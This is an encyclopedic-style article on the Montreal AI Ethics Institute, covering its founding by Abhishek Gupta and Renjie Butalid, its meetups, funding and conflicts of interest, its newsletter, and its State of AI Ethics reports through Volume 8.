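# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute: its founders, its leadership and its State of AI Ethics reports

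## The founders and the start of the institute, 2017 to 2019

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a small Canadian nonprofit that tries to make the ethics of artificial intelligence understandable to people outside the field. Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer, and Renjie Butalid, who then worked at McGill University's centre for entrepreneurship, founded it in 2018. Butalid has led it since Gupta's death in September 2024.

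MAIEI publishes The AI Ethics Brief, an email newsletter sent every two weeks, and the State of AI Ethics Report, a collection of essays by many contributors. The latest report is Butalid and Wright's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026). The institute's website also has a dictionary of AI terms and short plain-language summaries of academic papers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *About* page gives the institute's purpose as "democratizing AI ethics literacy". Butalid's foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025) describes this literacy as a civic skill that goes beyond knowing how a neural network works and includes reading a governance framework, noticing when a government is making policy, and getting heard while it does.

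### Some terms, and two other Montreal names

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) developed within the field of AI ethics, which studies how AI systems affect people and what the makers and users of those systems owe them. Most people in the field focus on present harms from systems already in use, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a camera network that tracks people without their consent.

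AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often focused on systems far more capable than those now in use. The term is broad. When Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada (2024), the federal industry department, announced a Canadian AI safety institute, the risks it had in mind included people misusing AI, which would also concern an ethicist.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. Some people in AI safety work mainly on dangers of about that scale. Connor Leahy, who heads the safety company Conjecture, introduced himself to a Canadian parliamentary committee as an expert on the catastrophic threats AI poses to the world, according to a Government of Canada transcript.

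MAIEI is separate from Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, though the two are easy to confuse because both are in Montreal. Mila is an academic centre for machine learning research and hosts training programs such as the one on its *AI4Good Lab* page. Each organization signed the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for the people who develop AI. Montreal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 306 signatories, including the city government and several universities. MAIEI did not write the declaration. ActuIA's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile on an AI news site, credits the project to Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal.

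### The meetups

Gupta turned to AI ethics while building a startup that used deep learning to predict how patients would respond to mental health treatment. In 2017 the United Nations invited him to its AI for Good summit in Geneva, where the discussions persuaded him that one startup could make only a small difference and that the larger problem was the ethics of the technology as a whole. *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (Akif, 2019), a profile for McGill's alumni magazine, reports that he was also motivated by his view that the important debates were happening behind closed doors and that public events on AI were mostly lectures, where ordinary citizens could only listen.

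So he organized something closer to a seminar. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024) notice, everyone did a set reading beforehand, discussed it in small groups at the meeting, and then came back together to compare what the groups had come up with. A shared reading gives newcomers something definite to talk about and keeps specialists from simply lecturing, since everyone can refer to the same text.

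The meetups were free and took place twice a month. According to Akif, an older French high school teacher and a young undergraduate might end up arguing about self-driving cars with people finishing doctorates in AI. Other evenings covered the future of work or who gets left out of a "smart city". By March 2019 the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 participants, but Akif did not specify whether that means 1,400 different people or 1,400 attendances. If it means attendances, and the group kept to its schedule from early 2017, the average evening drew around thirty people, which is about the right size for this format.

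The profile is friendly and needs some care. Akif wrote that Gupta led Canada's delegation to the 2018 summit in Geneva, but FWD50, a digital government conference where Gupta spoke, credited him with forming and leading Montreal's delegation, which sounds more likely. A Mo Akif also appears on the production team of MAIEI's 2026 report. If this is the same person, the connection came to light long after the profile was published.

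The best evidence that the meetups had an effect concerns the Montreal Declaration. Its organizers released a first draft for public consultation in November 2017. Dilhac told Akif that Gupta quickly set up seven meetings, one for each proposed principle, and that Gupta's group then wrote a substantial report on the draft. He said of the Declaration that this work had "no doubt contributed to its success". Dilhac was in a position to know, but he was also one of Gupta's main supporters, and he did not point to any passage that changed as a result. The meetings probably began before MAIEI existed as an organization. In December 2018, Gupta took points from the meetups to a G7 conference on AI and passed them on to Canadian officials there.

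### From a reading group to an institute

Gupta met Butalid in early 2017. Butalid was associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship, and Gupta wanted advice on how to fund a community for AI ethics in Montreal. The answer, as Butalid recalled in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Open Letter* (2024), was to build a startup organization around the community, "and the resources will follow". The two became friends. In May 2018 Butalid registered the web address montrealethics.ai, and the institute dates its launch to that month. Within a month, an article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* gave the institute its first public mention.

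The institute's early mission was grander than its present one. When Gupta signed the declaration on the institute's behalf, its entry in Déclaration de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration* described MAIEI's task as "defining humanity's place in a world increasingly characterized and driven by algorithms". The next sentence was more practical, promising to build public competence and equip people to take part in technical and policy decisions.

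Gupta was the researcher and the public face of the institute, while Butalid handled operations, fundraising and partnerships, mostly out of public view. This account comes from Butalid's letter, a tribute written a little over two months after Gupta's death, and no one would use a tribute to dispute the credit. But the older sources fit it well. Gupta gave the talks and signed the documents, usually as "Founder", and Akif's long profile mentions Butalid only once, in parentheses. Butalid sometimes spoke in public about the city's role in AI ethics, and McGill University's *Montreal puts stake in ground for ethical AI* names Butalid as co-founder, so the title isn't a later addition.

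By early 2019 the pair planned to do much more than run a reading group. Gupta told Akif that the field had been "mostly talk and very little action", and that he wanted tools people could use at work immediately. One was an open-access framework for judging mental health applications of AI, which he developed with Carl Mörch, a psychologist at the Université du Québec à Montréal. He also announced a twelve-month fellowship for ten researchers, which would begin that summer and cover bias in data sets, among other subjects. He was also concerned about automated political propaganda, and thought the best defence was a more competent citizenry. Gupta had won the Montreal startup scene's Community Organizer of the Year award in 2018, as Butalid recalled in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Honouring Abhishek Gupta at the Montreal Startup Community Awards 2024* (2024).

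### Legal status, money and staff

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) calls itself a "registered Canadian non-profit organization" in *Our Contributions Policy* (2020). In Canada, this is different from a registered charity, which can issue tax receipts to donors and files a yearly return that anyone can look up. MAIEI gives no charity number on its donation page, so it may not be a registered charity.

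The institute's money comes from donations, paid newsletter subscriptions and sponsored content, and the institute also invites corporate sponsorship. It has not made public how much comes from each source, its budget for any year, or what anyone there earns.

The number of staff is equally unclear. On its donation page, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says donations help pay for "our staff and tech stack". But in December 2024 Butalid described an institute with paid staff, researchers and funded projects as something still to be built. Both could be true if a few people have had part-time or occasional pay, but that's a guess. The Org's *Montreal AI Ethics Institute*, a business directory entry, lists 11 to 50 "employees" but still has Gupta at the top of its organization chart, so it deserves little weight. The strongest recent evidence is in Butalid and Wright, who name a team of five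 for the 2026 report, including themselves, but don't say who is paid.

### Working for the industry while running the institute

MAIEI could barely pay people, so its leaders needed other jobs, and Gupta's were in the industry that it wrote about. After finishing a computer science degree at McGill in 2015, he worked as a software engineer at Ericsson, the telecoms company. He then joined Microsoft as a machine learning engineer and sat on an internal board that reviewed the ethics of its commercial software engineering. He held that post by March 2019, and CCA's *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), a biography from the Council of Canadian Academies, lists him as still working at Microsoft and leading MAIEI two years later. He then moved to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where he became Director for Responsible AI.

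Gupta's conflict of interest at BCG was subtler than the one at Microsoft, which builds and sells AI. BCG described his work as advising clients and building "end-to-end responsible AI programs" for them, so his employer was selling AI ethics. A consultancy in that business benefits when companies believe that the problems are serious but that a good program can manage them. MAIEI's readers might reasonably want to know whether Gupta would have felt free to conclude that some systems can't be managed.

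Gupta's biographies, including the *Abhishek Gupta* page of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, openly listed his corporate job alongside his MAIEI post. But MAIEI seems to have no rule for handling such dual roles. Its contributions policy gives funders no control over its mission, events or publications, and bars it from taking money to lobby for particular laws. These are good rules, but they concern donors, and the policy doesn't cover directors' outside employers. The policy also has a weakness in how it treats donors. MAIEI generally names anyone who gives $10,000 or more, but any donor, including a technology company, can ask to stay anonymous.

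Daniel Schiff came closest to defending Gupta's position, in a Volume 7 essay on the newsletter's policy column. (The web edition has the placeholder "Author Name" as the byline, but the career the essay describes is Schiff's.) Schiff is a policy scholar who co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University and was the first Responsible AI Lead at the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Purdue's *Daniel S. Schiff* page. He wrote in the essay that he and Gupta had become industry leaders in AI ethics at the same time. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his bank job to 2022 and 2023, which would put Gupta's start as an industry leader at about 2022.

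Schiff conceded that these are "complex positions for ethicists to inhabit", but he took one because he and Gupta both believed that AI ethics "needs to be instantiated in practice". Public policy is one way to do that, and it is the main subject of Schiff's essay, but companies make many of the decisions about which systems to build and how to use them. An ethicist inside a company can influence those decisions before they are final. Schiff also mentioned the benefit of being able to compare notes with Gupta on the practical and organizational obstacles they both kept running into.

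This is a decent argument for having ethicists in companies, but a much weaker one for having the same person run an independent institute at the same time. Someone could accept it and still think Gupta should have handed MAIEI to somebody else when he joined Microsoft, or at least stepped back whenever the institute wrote about his employer. Schiff didn't address that question, though he was only writing a few lines in memory of a friend. He also isn't a neutral witness, since Purdue University's *The Montreal AI Ethics Institute* page lists MAIEI as a partner of his lab.

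He also gave no example of a product that either man changed or stopped. Confidentiality may have prevented this, but readers still have to take the practical half of the argument on trust, and MAIEI has since given some reason to doubt it. Its *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors* (2026) reported that some organizations had built governance that lasts, while others had "converted ethics into paperwork" or dropped it under cost pressure. An insider at one of the latter organizations would have had little influence.

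Some critics would go further. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognize the harms of these systems while holding space for their responsible use. They are criticizing how people talk about using AI, not corporate ethicists in particular, but a director of responsible AI holds the position they reject. The objection seems too strong as applied to Gupta, because it works only if nobody can make the systems acceptable, or if an ethicist's presence helps to sell systems that would otherwise have failed, and neither is obvious. The simpler worry about closeness to companies is harder to dismiss, and it also arises outside AI ethics. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the same charge against effective altruism, a movement whose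 members have done much to promote work on existential risk.

There is no sign that Microsoft or BCG ever influenced what MAIEI published. Comparing how the institute treated Microsoft during Gupta's years there with how it treated Google or Amazon would be one way to test this. A published rule on conflicts of interest would be a simpler remedy, and MAIEI could still use one. In 2025 Butalid wrote of building a venture-backed startup in digital assets and risk management, where the effects of AI on finance are "immediate, not theoretical". That is a smaller potential conflict than a job at Microsoft, but the 2020 policy doesn't cover it either.

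## The newsletter and the first six reports, 2020 to 2024

When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings in 2020, Gupta moved the reading groups online, where people outside Montreal could join. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics #9*, a newsletter issue from about May of that year, describes a session the institute ran with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI. People from many countries discussed when and how researchers should publish high-stakes AI work. The issue also invited readers to join five "learning communities", on subjects such as disinformation and machine learning security, which met every two weeks and wrote their reading lists together.

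MAIEI also published its explanations of papers, and its writing soon reached far more people than could attend a meeting in Montreal.

### The AI Ethics Brief

The newsletter began in 2020 as a weekly email called AI Ethics and had its present name, The AI Ethics Brief, by January 2021. Its *Sitemap* lists 36 issues for 2020 without dates, but the thirteenth announced the first State of AI Ethics Report, which came out in June. If the issues came out every week, the first appeared in about March or early April.

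The newsletter's issues were long for an email. The ninth had summaries of two research papers and six articles, an old essay from the institute's blog and a guest piece on using AI to design economic policy. Most of the article summaries were several paragraphs long, so readers could skip the originals.

Someone at the institute or an outside contributor read a research paper and wrote a full summary for the website. The newsletter carried a shorter version with a link, and a report might later reprint the full one. By 2021 the full summaries had a fixed form, with a short overview, the paper's argument under plain headings, and a last part called "Between the lines", where the writer could comment.

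Shortening the summaries for the newsletter could introduce errors. One paper in the ninth issue, by Denton and colleagues, concerned search results that leave out some groups of people. They proposed asking people whether they felt represented by the results, instead of having an algorithm sort everyone by race or gender. Their method used a determinantal point process, a statistical tool that scores a set of items higher the more they differ from each other. The full summary, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), mentioned this scoring, though not very clearly. The newsletter left it out and said the tool clusters similar things together, which is nearly the opposite of what it does. Readers with no mathematics would have understood the paper's purpose but misunderstood how its method worked.

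### Six volumes in twenty months

Volume 1, from June 2020, mostly collected material from the newsletter. MAIEI's staff wrote it. It ran to about 120 pages before the list of sources, with chapters on disinformation, jobs, security and who is responsible for what AI systems do. One summary covered an investigation by journalists into the insurer Allstate. Allstate's pricing algorithm would have raised premiums by as much as 20% for some customers who seemed unlikely to leave, but given less than 0.5% back to customers who were paying too much. Maryland's regulators refused the plan, but several other states approved it.

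The Montreal AI Ethics Institute brought in outside experts for *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which had 156 pages and nine chapters, on subjects including bias, privacy and labour. People from MIT, the consultancy Accenture and the AI Now Institute at New York University introduced some of the chapters. In a foreword, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, praised the series for its attention to what people were actually doing about AI ethics. Gal also called it "mostly Western-focused", like most work in the field, and Gupta made a similar complaint about the field in his introduction. Later volumes improved on this modestly, with profiles of researchers in Singapore and Mexico, an essay on AI in Vietnam and one contribution in Spanish.

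The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's 186-page *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* had an angrier tone. Google had just fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google called her departure a resignation. In the lead essay, MIT researchers Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio argued that the firing followed an old pattern in which institutions disbelieve, discredit and finally erase the work of Black women. They traced this pattern back to the poet Phillis Wheatley in the 1700s. Other chapters covered discrimination, misinformation and work in the gig economy.

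Volume 3 also had two corporate sponsors, Boston Consulting Group's BCG Gamma and the Royal Bank of Canada's Borealis AI. Gupta wrote that their support helped MAIEI keep its work free and pay contributors fairly. But BCG's chief AI ethics officer, Steven Mills, wrote the foreword, and staff from both sponsors introduced chapters. Gupta later went to work at BCG. To its credit, MAIEI disclosed the sponsorship in the volume, but a reader could fairly ask whether the sponsors had bought their space in it.

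The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* in April 2021. Its 189 pages dealt mainly with fairness, privacy and how people relate to machines. Edward Higgs, a historian at the University of Essex, opened the volume by comparing facial analysis by AI with earlier attempts to read character from faces. One of his examples was a 2016 paper by researchers who thought they had taught a computer to recognize criminals. Two critics replied that the computer had probably learned to detect smiles, because the convicts in the photographs looked glum and the other people didn't. The volume also profiled Connor Leahy, then a leader of the research group EleutherAI, who later warned Canadian parliamentarians about catastrophic risk.

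The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) came out in July and is about 200 pages long, with chapters on creativity, the environment and geopolitics. Readers had asked to hear more from the institute itself, so it added a section of essays by staff and community members. In several of these essays, Gupta gave engineers practical advice, such as planning a simple backup for when an AI system fails.

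The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* was the longest, at nearly 300 pages, and covered half a year instead of a quarter. It had new chapters on trends, on the design and governance of AI, and on the many regulations then in progress. Its contributors included academics and Kathy Baxter, who worked on ethical AI at the software company Salesforce. Gupta advised readers to look through the table of contents and start with whatever interested them.

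### One chapter up close

The 17-page environment chapter in Volume 5 is an example of how the editors worked. It has an opening essay, four research summaries and three short news items.

Shannon Egan, a former research intern at MAIEI, summarized a Greenpeace report on cloud computing contracts between technology companies and oil producers. Under one contract, Microsoft's tools were to help an ExxonMobil subsidiary pump up to 50,000 more barrels a day in Texas. Greenpeace estimated that this would add 3.4 million tonnes of emissions a year, equal to 21% of Microsoft's carbon footprint. Egan disagreed with Greenpeace's demand that the technology companies drop such contracts, arguing that others "would inevitably step in", and preferred carbon taxes or emissions trading. Egan may be right, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the cloud market, according to Egan's summary,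 so the oil companies might not easily find a replacement if all three withdrew.

Gupta summarized two papers on the emissions from training AI models. Strubell and colleagues had found that a single training run might cost only about $200, while the whole project, with some 4,800 runs, cost about $450,000. Lacoste and colleagues had built a calculator for these emissions and showed that they depend heavily on location. A unit of electricity caused about 20 grams of emissions in Quebec and 737 grams in Iowa. Gupta also pointed readers to a newer tool that does the accounting automatically and to a certificate for AI systems that MAIEI had proposed.

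In the fourth summary, Sarah Grant presented the political scientist Peter Dauvergne's argument that companies exaggerate what AI does for the environment. Efficiency makes production cheaper, he argued, and history suggests that companies then produce more, which can cancel out the savings. Grant added the economist Mariana Mazzucato's view that governments should work with companies on such problems as well as regulate them. Gupta summarized all the news items, which were about detecting sewage leaks with AI, the carbon cost of streaming video, and exaggerated hopes for AI as a climate solution.

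Asim Hussain, chair of the Green Software Foundation, wrote the opening essay, which was largely about making software more efficient. Dauvergne's argument directly challenges that approach, but the comments dealt with one paper at a time, and nobody in the chapter compared the two.

The chapter is also some evidence that Gupta's job at Microsoft didn't soften the institute's coverage, though one chapter can't settle the question. Gupta and Hussain, who also worked at Microsoft, wrote most of it, and they still published a summary that singled out a Microsoft contract and gave figures that embarrassed the company.

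### Wide coverage, chosen by hand

The reports were useful mainly because they covered so much and were free. A civil servant or a student could learn in an afternoon what dozens of papers had argued, including some behind paywalls. MAIEI published all six volumes under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. The writing was uneven but rarely technical, and readers could at least see from the comments that a paper was open to dispute.

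The selection is harder to defend. Gupta described Volume 2 as the team's attempt at "curating what we found to be the most insightful", and later volumes contained no stricter rule. Gupta's publication list describes Volume 5 as covering progress in the second quarter of 2021, but both of its papers on training emissions date from 2019. An article on AI in end-of-life care appears in Volumes 2 and 3, and a paper on algorithmic pricing appears in Volumes 4 and 5. From Volume 3 on, Gupta alone wrote the summaries of news articles, which took up about a quarter of most volumes, so a good deal of each report reflected his own reading.

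This matters more in something called "The State of AI Ethics" than in a reading list, because a reader might take the number of pages on a subject as a sign of how serious or common the problem is. The reports can't support that inference, and they contained little original data. Gupta was also inconsistent about how much they covered. He wrote in Volume 2 that it was "not a comprehensive overview by any means", but his publication list calls Volume 6 a comprehensive overview. The reports are best read now as a record of what one well-connected group found interesting before ChatGPT.

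### Gupta's carbon formula

Gupta's main technical contribution came from outside the institute. He chaired the standards working group of the Green Software Foundation, a membership organization that develops ways to measure and reduce the emissions of software. The group produced the Software Carbon Intensity specification, which gives any piece of software a score:

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

The Green Software Foundation's *Measure What Matters* defines the letters as follows:

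- E is the energy the software uses, across servers, networks and users' devices.
- I is the carbon intensity of that energy, meaning the emissions from each unit of electricity. It varies with the place and the time of day.
- M is the software's share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware it runs on, spread over the hardware's expected life.
- R is a unit of work, such as one user or one transaction.

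The numbers in this example are invented. A translation app uses 100 kilowatt-hours in a month, on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its share of the hardware emissions for the month is 10,000 grams, and it handles 50,000 requests. The score is (100 × 400 + 10,000) ÷ 50,000, or 1 gram per request. If the owner moves the app to a grid as clean as Quebec's, at 20 grams, the score falls to (100 × 20 + 10,000) ÷ 50,000, or 0.24 grams. Most of the remaining emissions come from the hardware, so the next step would be to use fewer machines or keep them longer.

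The score improves only if the software uses less energy, cleaner energy or less hardware, and a company can't lower it by buying carbon offsets. But the score is a rate, and warming depends on total emissions. Suppose the app becomes popular after the move and handles ten times as many requests, with energy and hardware growing in proportion. The score stays at 0.24 grams, while monthly emissions reach 120 kilograms, more than double the original 50. This is Dauvergne's objection again, and the formula doesn't address it unless someone also reports the total. Companies also choose R themselves, so two scores are comparable only when both use the same unit.

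The foundation published the first version in March 2022, a month after Volume 6. ISO made it an international standard in March 2024, under the title *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024). The bank UBS and the consultancy Accenture have used it, and the software company CAST estimated that it saved 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year on one application. That is less than a tenth of what a typical American car emits in a year, so the standard will have to be used very widely to matter.

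The Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits Gupta with leading the standard's development and describes it as a way to measure AI systems, though it covers software of every kind. The foundation now names Henry Richardson, an analyst at the environmental nonprofit WattTime, as the project's leader. Many people work on a standard like this, and it's hard to say how much of it was Gupta's work. He wrote publicly about its design in October 2021, while the group was still drafting it. His essay "The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems", from the same year, won a writing prize from the online magazine *The Gradient*. It treated the environmental harm from AI as a question of social justice too.

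### After February 2022

No report followed Volume 6 for more than three and a half years. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics in 2025* (2025) acknowledges the pause but doesn't explain it. Gupta had been the main contact for every volume and had written a large part of most of them. He moved to BCG around this time and may have been too busy to produce another. The gap included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rush of products and laws that came after it.

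The newsletter continued, going from issue 36 at the end of 2020 to issue 172 by late summer 2025. Even if it came out every week until Volume 6 and every two weeks from December 2024, around fifty issues must have appeared between Volume 6 and December 2024. The website also kept publishing summaries and essays, and had more than 800 pieces by 2025.

The institute was less visible in the press in 2022 and 2023. Its *Press* page, which lists opinion pieces and media coverage, has sixteen entries for 2021, five for 2022 and four for 2023, with none between March 2022 and May 2023. Activity picked up in 2024, with seven entries before Gupta's death that September. Several of the later articles were about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by employees without their employer's approval, and others addressed executives directly. One from 2023 presented AI governance as a chance for business leaders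 to "accelerate innovation and profitability", whereas Volume 3 had opened with an essay on Gebru's firing.

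## New leadership and two new reports, 2024 to 2026

Gupta died on September 30, 2024, at the age of 31. Over the next ten weeks, Butalid consulted friends, colleagues and advisers, and met the institute's small team. In the institute's open letter of December 9, he admitted that closing it had at times felt like "the most straightforward option". He decided to lead it instead, because he thought the work and the community around it were too important to let go.

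Butalid later described 2024 as the year he "returned to lead" the institute, which suggests that he had stepped back from it earlier, though he didn't say when. The contributors' page of the institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* also lists him as vice-president of business development at Metrika, presumably the digital assets startup he has written about.

### What became of the letter's goals

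Butalid promised an issue of *The AI Ethics Brief* every two weeks from December 10, 2024, and the small team kept to that schedule even though it had just lost its main writer. Issue 153 carried the open letter, and the newsletter's archive page dates issue 202 to October 27, 2026, which makes 49 more issues in 98 weeks.

Butalid also wanted 100,000 subscribers, but set no deadline. The institute had over 15,000 when he wrote the letter, over 17,500 by late summer 2025 and over 20,000 that November. It would reach 100,000 in 2040 if it kept adding 5,000 every eleven months, or around the end of 2030 if it kept growing by a third over the same interval. MAIEI doesn't seem to have given a figure for 2026, and the acknowledgments in Volume 8 thank the subscribers without giving a number.

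The goal of a "fully functioning institute" with paid staff, researchers and funded projects is the hardest to check. *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2025) said that MAIEI was still becoming financially sustainable and invited companies and foundations to sponsor the next report. There is no public sign of a funded research project since then, or of the memorial scholarship or seminar series at McGill that Butalid said he was planning, though MAIEI's website mentions scholarships as one use for donations.

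In the same newsletter issue, the institute added the goal of publishing the State of AI Ethics Report every year. It has met that goal so far, releasing Volume 7 on November 4, 2025 and Volume 8 on November 10, 2026.

### The team and its columns

Butalid and Connor Wright, MAIEI's director of partnerships, edited Volume 8. Kei Baritugo handled copy editing and marketing, Keilah Abello coordinated operations, and Mo Akif did the digital production. Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, was the institute's faculty director in 2025.

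Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, the third editor of Volume 7, runs Kairoi, an AI governance consultancy that partnered with MAIEI to produce the volume. Ganapini also co-founded a responsible AI consultancy. Both disclose this work in their biographies, as Gupta did with BCG, but the same concern remains that several people who shape what MAIEI publishes also earn money from companies that want help with AI ethics.

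The institute now runs three columns. The most substantial is AI Policy Corner, which it launched in March 2025 with Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). Students write the column, and each edition usually has one author and one reviewer. Most editions come from the students' work on AGORA, a database of AI laws, standards and other governance documents that GRAIL builds with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The students read each document with a fixed list of questions and categories, and two researchers check every entry.

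This gives the column a firmer base than most short policy commentary. A 2025 edition, for example, examined President Trump's executive order on AI education, which creates a task force and a national student competition. According to the column, the order concentrates on getting AI into schools and gives little attention to risks or safeguards, leaving open how schools will protect students' privacy. The editions listed on the institute's *Insights & Perspectives* page for September 2026 covered AI training for Texas public employees, the United Nations and military AI, and an American executive order on advanced AI.

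Recess covers subjects closer to daily life, such as how much AI students should use and who gets the data from a smartwatch. MAIEI added Tech Futures after Volume 7. Kherroubi Garcia has written for Tech Futures, whose subjects include public participation in technology and the effect of AI on knowledge.

The newsletter has changed too. In 2020 an issue was mostly summaries of other people's papers and articles. Issue 172 opens with a question the editors have been thinking about, summarises no academic papers, and ends its news section with a passage headed "MAIEI's Take and Why It Matters". This makes the editors' opinions easier to find and to challenge. Their main news item was the British government's threat to withdraw funding from the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, unless it focused on national security. The editors were right to worry about the institute's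 independence, but their conclusion that events had already turned it into "in effect, an arm of the UK government" was premature. By their own account, ministers were still pressing it to change, and the plan it had announced that April also covered health and the environment.

### Volume 7 and the argument about power

Volume 7, subtitled *AI at the Crossroads: A Practitioner's Guide to Community-Centered Solutions*, contains 48 essays by 58 contributors in 17 chapters. Its five parts cover governance, social justice, particular sectors (such as health and education), emerging technologies, and collective action. MAIEI dedicated the volume to Gupta.

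In his foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's report, Butalid argues that AI governance is "at its core, about power". He writes that the people who build AI systems have little to do with the people who live with the results, and that the way governments make policy keeps them apart. His best example is a thirty-day public consultation. A technology company can respond with a full-time policy team and a lobbying budget, while a community group has to find volunteers. Both have the same formal chance to respond, but the government hears far more from the company.

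That is a real mechanism, and it would explain why a consultation can look fair and still produce a one-sided policy. Butalid's remedy, raising public literacy, addresses it less well. He points out that a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI literacy, and calls this a "democratic deficit". But the community groups in his example already have the expertise, which is why the government wants to hear from them. They lack time and money, and a newsletter can't give them either. Literacy in his broad sense might still help a little, since it includes knowing that a consultation is happening, but longer deadlines and paid participation would help more.

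He names some alternatives: experiments by city governments, data cooperatives, and frameworks that give Indigenous peoples control over data about them. "These exist. They work," he writes, but he doesn't describe any results, so readers have to look for evidence in the essays that follow.

In the foreword, Butalid also cites an MIT report for the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, and says the cause is poor learning and integration, not the technology itself. He doesn't define failure, and the figure means very little without a definition. A company might count a pilot as a failure because nobody used the tool, because it made no measurable profit within a few months, or because it did damage. It might also count an inexpensive trial that it stopped after learning something useful, although that trial would have served its purpose. Butalid doesn't say how many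 companies the researchers studied, or how they distinguished bad integration from bad technology. The two are hard to separate, since a tool that can't adapt to how a company works could count as either.

Even if the statistic were flawless, it would measure whether companies profit from AI, while Butalid is writing about whether the public has a say. He links the two by saying that one "echoes" the other, but his argument about consultations would be just as strong without the statistic.

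Butalid stretched the evidence in a similar way in issue 172 of the newsletter, which reported a survey by the polling company Leger. Canadians were split on AI, with 34% calling it beneficial for society and 36% harmful. Butalid commented that when people say they want companies to regulate AI more, "they're really asking government to set the rules of the game". When asked who is mainly responsible for harm from AI, 57% of Canadians named the companies and only 11% the government. Someone can blame a company for a harm and still want the government to prevent it, so the survey neither supports nor refutes his reading.

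### How other countries deal with Washington and Beijing

The first essay after the introduction is by Jimmy Huang, a specialist in financial technology who advises MAIEI. It examines how the rest of the world is responding to the rival AI plans that the United States and China published within three days of each other in July 2025. The American plan favoured light regulation at home and protection for American firms, while China's called for international cooperation. Huang writes that most regional blocs are hedging by working with both powers and avoiding a commitment to either.

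In Africa, Kenya joined a network of AI safety institutes launched by the United States, while Egypt hosted a conference for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In Southeast Asia, Singapore worked with Japan and other members of that network on testing language models in several languages. The head of ASEAN, the region's main bloc, then spoke at the opening of a conference in Shanghai on the day China released its plan. In the Gulf, Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42, an Emirati company that had worked with Huawei. A Saudi fund joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although Saudi Arabia was signalling that it stood with the United States.

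Huang also covers the Council of Europe. Ten of its members and three other countries signed its treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024, and six more countries signed in 2025. China is not a party. Huang thinks the treaty's concern with human rights is hard to reconcile with the American aim of dominating international standards.

The essay's carefully reported dates weaken part of its case. The Saudi investment was in May 2024, the first signatures on the European treaty in September 2024, and Singapore's test results in February 2025, so none of these can be a response to plans that appeared in July 2025. They show that countries were already dealing with both powers, which may well be the more interesting finding. Huang concedes that the African Union had made no official response to the plans.

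A bloc can look like it is hedging when its members only disagree. Kenya and Egypt could each have picked the partner they preferred, without either of them hedging. Saudi Arabia is the strongest case of hedging because it was on both sides itself. Huang ends by asking whether such hedging can bring real independence or only delays the choice, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

### Actors, oil workers and grandchildren

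Most of the volume covers more concrete subjects. Wright, Kherroubi Garcia and Baritugo (2025) describe several of the essays in a sponsored article that shares the report's title, *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*. Representatives of ACTRA, the Canadian performers' union, wrote about the protections the union had recently won against AI copies of actors. These protections are based on consent, payment and control. Amanda Silvera, a voice actor, proposed a system for licensing a person's voice or likeness and monitoring how AI companies use it. Ryan Burns and Eliot Tretter, who study how digital technology changes work in oil and gas, examined AI in Alberta's oil industry. They argued for a move to cleaner fuels that harms workers as little as possible.

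Denise Williams, former head of the First Nations Technology Council, wants people to judge AI systems by their effects on future generations. According to Wright and colleagues, Williams suggests asking how a system will affect "our languages, lands, and grandchildren", which stories it will amplify or erase, and what later generations will inherit from its design.

These questions raise concerns that a standard risk assessment could easily miss. Suppose a government wants to use a chatbot in an Indigenous language. A standard assessment would check its accuracy and its handling of personal data. Williams's questions would also lead reviewers to ask whether the chatbot will erode the differences between local dialects, or whether children will learn the language from it instead of from their elders. The questions are less helpful when the answers conflict. A data centre might bring a community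 money for language teaching but also drain its river, and the questions don't settle who should decide, or how. An Indigenous community might reasonably answer that the decision belongs to it, which is again a matter of power, as Butalid pointed out.

### Volume 8: Power, Fracture, Resistance

Volume 7 searched for things that work. By May 2026, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute invited contributions to Volume 8, it had become more pessimistic. The editors wrote that AI power was concentrating in fewer hands, governance was getting weaker, and new resistance was coming from workers, artists and communities. The three words of the subtitle refer to these three developments.

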